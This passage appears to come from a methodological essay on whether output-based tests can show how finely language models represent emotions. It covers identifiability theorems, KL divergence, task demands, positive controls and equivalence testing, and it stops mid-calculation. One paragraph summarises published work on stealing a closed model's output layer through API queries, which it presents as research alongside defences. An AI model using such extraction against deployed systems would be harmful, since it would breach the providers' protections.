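Recovering a final hidden state with M entries takes at least M + 1 words whose output vectors differ in M independent directions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has hidden states with 768 entries and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The five comparison words for Tom's story provide four equations, which leave 764 dimensions of the final hidden state undetermined, so two stories could match on those words and still have different final hidden states. The full vocabulary provides far more equations than unknowns. If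 the differences between output vectors cover all 768 dimensions, two stories that produce exactly the same probability for every token must have identical final hidden states.

Outsiders can sometimes obtain the output vectors of a closed model as well. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire output layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They confirmed that the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 2,048 entries, respectively. They also found the exact hidden-state size of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its entire output layer would cost less than $2,000.

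The size of the hidden state can show in the outputs because the model calculates every token's score from that state. If every hidden state has 1,024 entries, the scores of tens of thousands of tokens are all combinations of the same 1,024 numbers, and this pattern becomes visible in the scores from enough prompts. The recovery is only "up to symmetries", meaning that it can't distinguish between versions that produce the same outputs. With enough probabilities, an outsider could in principle then calculate a closed model's final hidden states, with the same ambiguity. This depends on what the company's interface returns, and Carlini and colleagues also discuss defences.

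### Information that appears only in later text

The model uses its final hidden state only to predict the next token. When Tom's story ends with a full stop, that token may well be "He" or "The", whether Tom feels guilt or fear. The probabilities there could be the same for both emotions even if hidden states in earlier layers, or at earlier positions, separate them clearly. At later positions, the model can draw on those earlier states, so the difference may appear in the probabilities only after somebody adds "Tom felt".

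A thorough output-based probe would therefore add many continuations to each story and compare the probabilities that follow. If the probabilities differ after even one continuation, the hidden states must differ. Failing to find such a continuation is less conclusive, because nobody can try them all.

This difference can't be traced to a particular layer. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer before, so if the outputs differ, the states in every layer must differ at one or more positions. In the earliest layer, the difference may only be in the words themselves, such as "stole" in one story and "robber" in the other. The model could retain this information and work out that Tom feels guilty only when it reaches "Tom felt". The output therefore shows that the model can make the distinction, but not whether it did so before reaching those words. Psychologists had the same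 difficulty with off-line tasks.

### Two models with identical outputs

Mathematicians call a property identifiable if the observable data determine it. Applied to language models, the question is how much two models must have in common internally if their outputs are the same. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic theorem. It makes four assumptions:

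- Both models compute probabilities from scores of the form u_w · h, as above.
- Their final hidden states have the same number of entries, M.
- They give exactly the same probability to every word in every context.
- There are M pairs of words for which the differences between output vectors point in M independent directions, in both models. This is the diversity condition.

Then there is a single invertible matrix A such that, for every text x,

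h′(x) = A h*(x),

where h′ and h* are the final hidden states of the two models. An invertible matrix can rotate, stretch, squash and shear the space, but it never merges two different points. A second invertible matrix relates the output vectors.

The proof uses the equations for log ratios. Because the probabilities are equal, each pair of words gives

(u′_a − u′_b) · h′(x) = (u*_a − u*_b) · h*(x).

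With the M differences as the columns of matrices L′ and L*, the M equations become L′ᵀh′(x) = L*ᵀh*(x). The diversity condition makes L′ invertible, so h′(x) = Ah*(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀ. A doesn't depend on x, so the same matrix maps h*(x) to h′(x) for guilt stories, fear stories and everything else.

Diversity is a mild assumption for a language model, since vocabularies are usually much larger than hidden states and randomly chosen vectors almost always satisfy it. Requiring exactly equal outputs is a much stronger assumption, because two separately trained models practically never have them. Roeder and colleagues therefore compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' representations at the last layer were closer to being linear transformations of one another than those at three earlier layers. This agrees with the theorem, although the four models don't meet its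 assumptions, because their outputs and hidden-state sizes differ.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes two of the assumptions, diversity and equal size. Without diversity, part of the final hidden state may have no effect on any score. In the two-entry example, this would happen if every output vector had zero as its second entry. The states for guilt and fear would still differ, but the next-word probabilities would be identical. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same outputs exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their states that affect scores, while the other parts can differ in any way.

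They also consider questions that follow a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" For some models and questions, a linear probe on the final hidden state of the text alone can reproduce the probabilities the model will give to the answers after reading the question. They prove that, under a condition on which parts of the state are involved, this kind of linear relation between the states before and after the question holds either in all models with the same outputs or in none. If it held for "What does Tom feel?", a linear probe at the end of the story could recover the model's later answer in every model with those outputs. The theorem doesn't establish that any actual model has this property for emotions.

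### What a linear change of coordinates preserves

Suppose a third story, about pride, gives the state (2, 1). Guilt, at (−2, 1), is 4 units from pride and 2 from fear. If we divide the first entry of every hidden state by ten and multiply the first entry of every output vector by ten, all the scores stay the same. For example, "guilty" now has the output vector (−10, 1) and the guilt state is (−0.2, 1), so the score is still 3. But guilt is now only 0.4 units from pride, and still 2 from fear. The outputs are therefore the same whether valence dominates the distances between states or hardly affects them.

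*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* points out that next-word training determines the final state at best up to an invertible linear map, which can change distances, unlike a rotation. Claims about granularity therefore divide into those that hold under any invertible linear map and those that depend on distances.

| Claim about the final hidden state | Survives an invertible linear change? |
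|---|---|
| Guilt and fear stories have different states | Yes |
| A linear probe can separate guilt from fear | Yes |
| The state carries information about the emotion beyond its valence | Yes |
| Guilt is closer to shame than to fear | No |
| Valence accounts for more of the spread than specific emotions do | No |
| Grouping states by distance gives two clusters, pleasant and unpleasant | No |

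Outputs therefore can't show how a model represents a distinction in the geometric sense, one of the three senses set out at the beginning. A large contrast in bits doesn't mean the states for guilt and fear are far apart either. The contrast is the product of a difference between states and a difference between output vectors, so long output vectors can turn a tiny difference between states into a large contrast.

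The theorems describe which models are possible, but training may produce only some of them. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often find parallel differences between a model's vectors, such as the difference between "easy" and "easiest" and the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Models with the same outputs could have vectors distorted enough to hide this pattern, so training or architecture probably keeps the distortions small. Distances may therefore agree across real models more closely than the theorems guarantee.

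Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a stronger result that applies to earlier layers. If training fixes a network's outputs, then it also fixes the states at an earlier layer up to rotation, reflection and translation, with some error. If the later layers change distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the error is proportional to √(2L + L²), so it vanishes when they preserve distances exactly. Rotations, reflections and translations don't change distances, so this result would recover much of the information shown as lost in the table. But Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether the later layers meet this limit on distortion. The limit also rules out layers that merge different states, at least neighbouring ones. Outputs are most misleading when a model separates guilt from fear early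 on but drops the distinction before its output, and such a model would violate the limit.

### Two models with nearly identical outputs

Since real models never match exactly, it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent states. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ_w p(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)],

averaged over texts. It is zero when two models have the same probabilities, and it gives little weight to words that the first model considers very unlikely.

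Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations. If the vocabulary has at least M + 1 words, the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' final hidden states are far from being linear transformations of each other. Two invented models with four emotions illustrate the construction. In both models, the output vector for each emotion's word is ten times the hidden state for that emotion's story.

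| Story | Hidden state in model A | Hidden state in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Shame | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Pride | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Joy | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

After every story, both models give the correct word a probability of about 99.99 per cent, and the KL divergence between their outputs is below 0.0005. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. In model A, a straight line separates the two unpleasant emotions from the two pleasant ones. In model B, guilt and shame are on opposite sides, with pride and joy between them, so no straight line separates the two pairs. A linear probe for valence would therefore succeed in A and fail in B, although both models distinguish all four emotions.

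Lengthening the output vectors brings the two models' probabilities even closer without changing the hidden states. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models' outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity between their hidden states, which is 1 when the states are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

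They found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers they trained separately. In one, the states for trucks were between those for cars and ships, and in the other, they were between those for cars and horses. But the classifiers were more similar in accuracy than in outputs, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. The researchers had also limited the states to two entries each, which leaves few ways to arrange ten classes. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large language models may be less prone to the problem.

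The outputs of models A and B differ, but only among the unlikely words. After the guilt story, "ashamed" is about 22,000 times as probable as "proud" in A, and the ratio is reversed in B. Collecting 82 answers from either model, as Zhou and colleagues did with ChatGPT, would almost never show this difference, but measuring the two words' surprisal would show it immediately.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the logit distance, which is the typical size of the difference between two models' scores after centring each model's scores on zero. This measure gives unlikely words their full weight. They prove that a small logit distance does guarantee linearly similar states, and that a concept which a linear probe can read from one model is then approximately readable from the other. If no word's probability falls below some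 minimum τ, KL divergence also limits the logit distance, but only with a factor of 4(ln τ)²/τ. With 50,000 words, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

In an experiment on pictures of birds, researchers trained "student" networks to imitate the output probabilities of a "teacher". Each bird belonged to one of 33 classes and had one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. Students that minimised KL divergence identified the class slightly more accurately than the teacher (93 per cent against 91). But a linear probe could recover the attribute from their states only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 3 per cent by chance. For students that minimised differences in scores, the probe succeeded 72 to 75 per cent of the time. Those students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the two groups did not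 imitate it equally well, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with language models. It does show that a network can match another on the coarse label while losing a finer distinction the other makes.

This is a reason for emotion tests to record the probabilities of words that a model would hardly ever choose. But training does the least to correct these probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues caution that the scores of unlikely words may be partly noise. A preference for "ashamed" over "proud" at probabilities of one in a million is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents guilt unless it recurs across many guilt stories.

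## Why might a test miss a distinction that the model represents?

A model can produce the same output for guilt and fear even though its hidden states differ, and no test based only on outputs can detect the difference. Most tests also miss distinctions they could detect, because they record only part of the output, such as a rating, the probabilities of a few words or the answer to one question. A distinction missing from that part may be obvious in the rest, so the model can seem to represent emotions more coarsely than it does.

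### Answers that cannot express the distinction

Suppose a model reads Tom's story and a story about a robbery, and rates how each main character feels from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). If it answers −2 both times, the ratings don't show whether it distinguishes guilt from fear, because the scale only measures how good or bad a feeling is. A scale with more points would record finer differences in how bad the characters feel, but it still wouldn't record which emotion they feel.

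Öhman and Mohammad used the judgments of individual GoEmotions raters to calculate how much information such a scale leaves out. The broad groups that a rater's choices belong to carry 2.23 bits, and the specific emotions add 3.11 bits. Scoring only the groups therefore discards 3.11 / (2.23 + 3.11), or 58 per cent, of the information in the raters' answers. It would discard as much from the answers of a model that made all the raters' distinctions.

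Word probabilities sometimes have the same problem. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studies sentences in which "he" could mean either of two men, John or Bill. The model gives "he" a single probability, which doesn't show which man it takes "he" to mean, so the researchers had to ask explicit questions. In an emotion test, "upset" is nearly as ambiguous, since people can be upset out of guilt, fear or grief.

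### Words that all fit the story

Asking a model whether "guilty" and "ashamed" fit Tom has the same weakness as the reading-time experiments of 2003. If Tom feels both, the model should answer yes to both questions, whether or not it distinguishes guilt from shame.

Adding details that rule one word out is the obvious fix, but it can make the test harder in other ways. Pasternak (2026) ran into this problem in a study of emphasis, reported in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. In one item, a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. The model should prefer "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" to "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar", but the background leaves open whether the pub also serves food there, so the second sentence could also be true. For some models, Pasternak tried backgrounds that explicitly contradicted the wrong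 sentence. The models did worse, which Pasternak attributes to the more complicated backgrounds.

### Scores at the floor or the ceiling

A test can't show differences between items if a model gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cho (2026) tested whether models, like people, draw some inferences more readily than others. People who read "John ate some cookies" readily infer that he did not eat all of them, but they are less likely to infer from "The coffee is warm" that it is not hot. Cho used 60 word pairs like some/all and warm/hot, with 100 sentences for each pair.

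The Qwen2 models, released in 2024, often scored close to 100 per cent when Cho asked them to choose between two numbered interpretations. Scores that high leave almost no room for a difference between "some" and "warm" to show. They also may not reflect the inference, because the inferred interpretation was always option 1, and a model that always answered "1" would have had a perfect score.

When Cho instead compared the probabilities of the two sentences, the same models scored very low. But the inferred sentence, such as "The movie is not excellent", had an extra "not", and an extra word usually makes a sentence less probable. The models therefore scored near the maximum with one method and near the minimum with the other, possibly for reasons unrelated to the inference.

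### Labels the model would not have chosen

Iyer and colleagues gave their seven models 36,308 GoEmotions comments with exactly one label each. One prompt asked the model to name the emotion in one word of its choice. The others asked it to choose from all 28 labels, seven groups, or four groups. A program matched each answer to a permitted label, using a table of synonyms for the free answers, and marked the answer wrong if nothing matched.

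Between 18.5 and 49.3 per cent of the free answers matched no label. The researchers read through unmatched answers and found plausible emotion words that aren't in GoEmotions, including near-synonyms of its labels, as well as answers that ignored the requested format. For the comment "Btw–I love your flair!", which raters had labelled "love", Llama-3.2-1B answered "Positive Emotional State". The model may have recognised love and described it broadly, or it may have registered only something pleasant. A near-synonym suggests a finer distinction than a phrase like this one does, but the test counts both as the same error.

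When the prompt included the full list of labels, five of the seven models gave unmatched answers less than 3 per cent of the time. Accuracy was between 8.2 and 16.1 per cent without the list, and rose to between 20.6 and 26.5 per cent with it in the six larger models. The comments were the same both times, so a lot of what the models had lacked was knowledge of which words the researchers would accept.

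Accuracy is a poor summary here, because 35 per cent of the comments are labelled "neutral". A program that always answered "neutral" would beat all six of these models while distinguishing nothing. The researchers therefore also report macro F1. For a single label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For a given label, precision is the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall is the share of comments with that label that the model identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 averages F1 over the labels, so "grief", with 39 comments, counts as much as "neutral", with 12,823. A program that always answers "neutral" would have a macro F1 of only about .02 on 28 labels.

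For Llama-3.2-1B, the list reduced macro F1 from .089 to .055, although it also reduced the share of unmatched answers from 49 to 19 per cent. The model's scores are so close to the floor that we can infer little from them about which emotions it distinguishes. But a linear probe recovers the labels from its hidden states about as well as from those of the larger models.

### Why coarser labels raise the scores

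All seven models scored higher when the prompt asked them to choose from four groups than from 28 labels, which could suggest that they represent sentiment more clearly than specific emotions. Iyer and colleagues checked this by replacing each answer to the 28-label prompt with its group. The table gives macro F1 for the six larger models.

| Model | 28 labels | Asked for 7 | 28 mapped to 7 | Asked for 4 | 28 mapped to 4 |
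|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | .225 | .338 | .334 | .357 | .376 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .242 | .335 | .375 | .351 | .438 |
| Gemma-2-2B | .208 | .329 | .371 | .410 | .488 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .250 | .347 | .370 | .413 | .440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | .245 | .349 | .357 | .433 | .398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .289 | .366 | .360 | .409 | .433 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored .242 on the 28 labels, and the same answers scored .438 after being mapped to four groups. Asking the model directly for one of the four groups gave only .351. Mapping scored higher than asking directly for five of the six models with four groups, and for four of the six with seven groups. The exception with four groups was Qwen2.5-3B, where 17.5 per cent of the answers matched none of the 28 labels and so couldn't be mapped to a group.

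After labels are merged, mistakes within a group, such as answering "anger" for disgust, no longer count. This raises the score whether the model's representation is coarse or fine. Suppose two models label texts about guilt, fear, pride and relief, with equal numbers of each. The first recognises only valence and guesses between the two emotions of that valence, so it is right half the time. The second separates all four emotions but answers "fear" for guilt and "guilt" for fear, so it is also right half the time. Both models score 100 per cent if only valence is scored.

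An improvement of this kind is therefore evidence of neither a coarse nor a fine representation. A confusion matrix would distinguish the two invented models, because the rows for guilt and fear are the same in the first model, apart from chance differences, and completely different in the second.

It is less clear why asking a model directly for the four groups often does worse than mapping its emotion labels to them. The group name "ambiguous" may be part of the reason. GoEmotions uses it for surprise, curiosity, confusion and realization, which is not what people usually mean by an ambiguous sentiment. If a model labels a curious comment "curiosity", mapping converts that to "ambiguous", which is correct. If asked for the sentiment, the same model might well answer "neutral". Unfamiliar label names can therefore cause errors even when there are only four labels.

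### Explicit questions and task demands

Task demands are whatever a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use arithmetic to distinguish task demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum more difficult, but turning it into a word problem adds a task demand, because someone who can add may still misread the text. Similarly, a model that has to answer "1" for guilty or "2" for ashamed must infer what Tom feels and also keep track of which number stands for which emotion.

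Hu and Levy (2023) showed in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that explicit questions can fail to reveal what a model has learned. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can measure the two probabilities directly, or can quote the phrase to the model, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the two words as answers. Both methods would give the same numbers if the model could report its own predictions perfectly.

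Hu and Levy compared reading a model's word probabilities directly with asking the model questions. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google, with up to 3 billion parameters, and three early OpenAI models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between two words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), and judge grammar. Direct probabilities did at least as well as questions in nearly every case, and the two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from simple word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested.

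Hu and Frank then asked whether task demands hurt weaker models more. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. They compared asking the models explicit questions with measuring their probabilities directly. They also compared requiring the models to write the correct answer with requiring them only to give it a higher probability than the alternatives.

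In larger models, the less demanding method had a smaller advantage on word prediction (p = .005), analogies (p = .009) and, less convincingly, grammar (p = .046). Its advantage did not change significantly with model size on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

The Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above chance on the grammar questions at every size tested, so their scores couldn't show whether the larger models had learned more grammar. The same could happen in a study of emotions. If a small model confuses guilt with grief in its answers and a larger one doesn't, the larger model may represent the emotions more finely, or it may only be better at answering questions.

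Task demands can also distort comparisons between models and people. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher, Lampinen, added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as the people or better.

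### Newer models and unusual wording

Some papers, such as *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), still cite Hu and Levy as a reason to prefer probabilities, but results since Hu and Levy are more mixed. According to Pasternak's summary, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that in sufficiently large models, judgments given in answer to questions were slightly more accurate than probabilities.

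Pasternak tested 17 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. The test used 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in which word was emphasised, with capitals, italics or other markers. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" answers "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not.

All 17 models assigned the correct sentence a higher probability more often than chance. In the smaller models, comparing probabilities was more accurate than asking questions. In the three largest Gemma 4 models, however, asking which sentence was better was much more accurate, though in two of them the result depended on the wording of the question.

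Pasternak suggests that models seldom emphasise a word unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities gives a noisy result. Asking the model to choose between the sentences avoids this problem because both are already in the prompt. A second experiment replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of symbols. Comparing probabilities still did better than chance, but its accuracy fell by a larger proportion than when the model was asked to choose, as Pasternak's explanation predicts.

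Something similar may happen with emotions. A model that usually conveys guilt by describing a knot in the stomach might give both "remorseful" and "ashamed" very low probabilities after "he felt", with little difference between them, and still choose correctly when asked. Measuring probabilities therefore also imposes task demands. Cho also found only weak correlations between the two methods, typically .10 to .25, so a null result from one doesn't reliably predict the result from the other.

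### Is the model's competence at fault?

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished a person's knowledge of a language (competence) from how the person uses it in particular conditions (performance). People who know English grammar still stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" because it strains their working memory, but they can often work it out with more time.

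In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Katzir (2023) argues that language models have no such gap and that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". When ChatGPT couldn't explain a similar sentence, Katzir asked it to think longer, and it repeated that the sentence had no clear interpretation. A language model doesn't get tired or distracted, and it computes the same probabilities each time it processes the same text. On this view, if a model confuses guilt with shame, it doesn't know the difference.

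Hu and Levy reply that a model can contain information and still fail to use it when answering a question. Their results support this, since the same models had the right probabilities but gave wrong answers. They also suggest treating the probabilities of ordinary sentences as the model's competence and its answers to questions as its performance. This is harder to maintain after Pasternak's study, because it would mean that the larger Gemma 4 models performed better than their competence allows. Pasternak proposes that the two methods measure different abilities of equal standing, roughly like speaking and understanding.

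Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. Besides task demands, they name two reasons why a model may fall short of its competence. The first is that its mechanisms can interfere with one another. For example, some small networks trained on arithmetic had learned a general method, but memorised answers still spoiled their results on new problems. The second is too little computation, which they illustrate with Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal computation before predicting a word. In one test sentence, somebody making lamps out of glow sticks and jars needs larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to fill in what that was.

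The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions, but after more repetitions it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". This contradicts Katzir's claim that more time and resources don't help a language model. Asking ChatGPT to think longer was a weak test of that claim, because ChatGPT answered without first writing out any reasoning.

Part of the dispute depends on what "represents" means. If a model represents guilt whenever somebody can decode it from the hidden states, a wrong answer to a question is weak evidence that the representation is missing. If the model must also use the information, Katzir's position is more persuasive, because failing to use the distinction in a task is then part of lacking it. Even so, a model that fails to use the distinction in one task may use it in others.

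### What would count against a fine representation?

If researchers blame every failure on the test, nothing can refute the claim that a model represents emotions finely. Millière and Rathkopf describe an argument about analogies that could become impossible to refute in the same way. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models solve letter puzzles as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues answered that the new puzzles require counting, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. They may be right, and researchers can check by giving the models that tool. But if the models still failed, someone could keep blaming other task demands.

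Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for attributing a model's failure to a task demand. The demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. The first condition can be tested. If a model failed to distinguish guilt from shame because the labels were unfamiliar, it should succeed with familiar ones. If it uses the same unfamiliar labels correctly for other closely related emotions, the labels are probably not the problem.

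The second condition rules out some excuses altogether. For example, working out whether a character wants to make amends or hide is much of what telling guilt from shame involves. If a model can't do that, the failure can't be excused by saying that the model represents guilt and shame separately but lacks some other ability the test requires.

Several failures are harder to explain away than one. Suppose that we initially consider it equally likely that a model does or doesn't distinguish guilt from shame. A mediocre test finds a difference half the time if the model makes the distinction, and 5 per cent of the time by chance if it doesn't. After one null result, the odds that the model makes the distinction are

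0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53,

which is a probability of about 34 per cent. After five independent null results, the odds are 0.53⁵, or about 0.04, and the probability is about 4 per cent. But the tests must have different weaknesses for this calculation to apply. Five questionnaires with the same unfamiliar labels are little better than one.

The claim also has to be specific enough for outputs to count against it. Almost any output is compatible with "the model represents emotions finely somewhere", so a test needs a claim such as "the model uses the difference between guilt and shame when it continues a story". Suppose that stories that fit only one of the words "guilty" and "ashamed" raise the probability of both equally, and that the model predicts the same actions for guilty and ashamed characters. Suppose also that, when asked, it can't tell guilt from shame but reliably tells guilt from fear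 in the same format. These results would be strong evidence against the specific claim, even if a linear probe could still separate guilt from shame in the hidden states.

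## How can a finding of no difference be made informative?

A test that finds no difference between guilt and shame in a model's outputs counts against the model representing that distinction only if the test would probably have detected a real difference. Researchers can work out that probability, but they have to plan for it before they see any results.

Suppose a researcher uses a match/mismatch test to check whether a model distinguishes guilt from shame when it predicts a word. The published stories each fit several emotions, so the researcher writes new ones, each in two versions with the same events. In one story, Anna forgets her sister's birthday dinner. In the guilt version, she keeps picturing her sister watching the door and wonders how to make it up to her. In the shame version, she keeps picturing the guests talking about her and hopes not to meet any of them. Both versions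 end with "The next morning, Anna felt".

Before testing a model, the researcher asks people how well "guilty" and "ashamed" fit each version of a story, and keeps only the stories where people clearly prefer a different word for each version.

Both words then follow both versions. The four surprisals combine into the same kind of contrast as the earlier one between guilt and fear stories, halved to give the average advantage, in bits, of the word that matches:

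d = ½ {[S(ashamed | guilt version) − S(guilty | guilt version)] + [S(guilty | shame version) − S(ashamed | shame version)]}.

Each word serves once as the match and once as the mismatch, so a general preference for either cancels, as before.

The sentence opening can also affect the result, and a result from one opening may not hold for others, so the researcher averages d over several openings. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) relates this problem to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, where researchers treat the particular items they used as if no others were possible.

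### How small a difference would matter?

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can only show that it is smaller than some amount they care about, which they have to specify. In studies of lower back pain, that amount is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients begin to report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal".

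Nobody has established such a threshold for emotion words in language models. Half a bit is one reasonable choice. It means that the ratio of the matching word's probability to the other word's is about 1.4 times what it would be if the model had no preference. The researcher could also set the threshold at a fraction of a larger difference, such as an eighth of the difference between guilt and fear.

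Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers without a better criterion use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This makes sense when every observation needs another human participant, but it is less convincing for language models, because a researcher can usually write more stories.

### Positive controls of graded difficulty

A positive control is a comparison between things known to differ, included to show that the test can detect differences. A single easy control isn't enough, because a test that detects a 6-bit difference between guilt and pride may still miss a half-bit difference between guilt and shame. The controls should be nearly as difficult as the target comparison.

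| Comparison, in the same format | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Guilt and shame, with the feeling named in the story | The format or the scoring doesn't work |
| Guilt and pride | The model's predictions don't even reflect valence |
| Guilt and fear | The test can't detect distinctions within a valence, or the model doesn't make them |
| Guilt and disappointment | The same, for emotions that are closer together |

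A model can pass the first control by just repeating a word, so that control checks only the format. The last two controls are less certain, because a model may not be able to tell two emotions apart even if people can. If the guilt–fear comparison shows no difference, the researcher should look for a test that can detect one before drawing any conclusion about shame.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text to different parts of a network, and it includes a control of about the right size. Five versions of one routing method were all equivalent to each other within a margin of 0.03 on the error measure. Another method differed from the best of them by 0.033, and the test detected this difference. The measurements were therefore precise enough to detect a difference about as large as the margin.

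### Checking competence first

A model may also fail because it can't do the task at all. A competence gate is a preset minimum score on a simpler task that a model must reach before researchers interpret its results on the main test. Sion (2026) used one in *Before the Choice*, a study of whether a model represents an option it doesn't choose. The models read rules describing two branching paths and had to pick the better first step.

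Qwen3-4B was right 9 times out of 16 on the shortest paths, when guessing would give 8. This was below the 70 per cent threshold, so Sion didn't examine its hidden states. Two larger models also failed. Gemma-4-31B-it passed, and in a further check it got all 60 of the short problems right and 48 of 60 longer ones.

A pass/fail test of sixteen problems is imprecise, because a model that answers 80 per cent of such problems correctly would still fail it about one time in five. But Qwen3-4B was also close to chance on longer paths, so stopping was probably the right decision.

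Sion used a classifier to read the hidden states. It identified how the rejected path continued 47.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two answers. As a second check, Sion tested whether the classifier could identify a state on the *chosen* path. It did so only 39.9 per cent of the time, far below the preregistered threshold of 80 per cent, which was recorded before the researchers saw the data. Sion therefore called the first result inconclusive.

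With more data and a different layer, the score on this control rose to 88.6 per cent. The classifier still identified the rejected path's continuation only 52.1 per cent of the time (p = .18). Because the control score was high, this null result is now evidence about what this classifier can detect. When the rules came in a different order, the classifier identified the continuation 70.3 per cent of the time, so even the better-supported null result applies only to one arrangement of the text.

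For Anna's story, guilt against fear would be a suitable gate, but guilt against shame would not, because only models that already make that distinction would pass. The gate must also include items that a model would fail if it gave the same answer regardless of the story. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes how LLaMA2-70B passed a test about tactless remarks by treating the speaker as ignorant, whatever the story said.

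### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher can easily run more prompts, changing the wording until a difference appears or disappears. Lin recommends preregistering in two stages. The researcher first registers how to develop and check the test, then registers the final experiment before collecting its data. For guilt and shame, the second registration would specify the stories, openings, model versions, exclusion rules, controls and smallest difference of interest.

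It should also name the main comparison. If a model makes no distinction, four independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level have an 18.5 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Lin recommends correcting for this when there are several main tests, and labelling everything else as exploratory.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of equality

A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true average difference were zero. A difference usually counts as significant if the p-value is below .05. A larger p-value means the data would not be very surprising if the true difference were zero, but they may be no more surprising if it is half a bit.

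Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, simulates an experiment in which the effect is real and the test detects it half the time. One run gave p = .028 and the next gave p = .817, though only the random sample had changed. A high p-value can therefore look like strong evidence of no effect even when the effect is real.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and nearly all based that claim on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models work as well after researchers shrink them, rules out this mistake in its preregistration: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

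*Evidence against vs. in favour of a null hypothesis* argues that a non-significant p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, even in a large study. This is true of the p-value alone, because it is calculated without specifying what the data would look like if there were a difference. The earlier calculation with five null results avoided this problem by assuming a rate at which each test would detect a real difference. In practice, researchers have to justify that rate.

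### An equivalence test with 24 stories

An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as the smallest one that matters, rather than that there is no difference. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against the smallest difference that matters in each direction. Researchers conclude that the difference is too small to matter only if both tests are significant.

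Suppose 24 stories give an average d of 0.10 bits with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error is 1.0/√24, or 0.204. A standard test gives t = 0.10/0.204 = 0.49 and p = .63, so there is no significant difference. For a range of ±0.5 bits, the two one-sided tests are

t = (0.10 + 0.5) / 0.204 = 2.94, p = .004

t = (0.10 − 0.5) / 0.204 = −1.96, p = .03.

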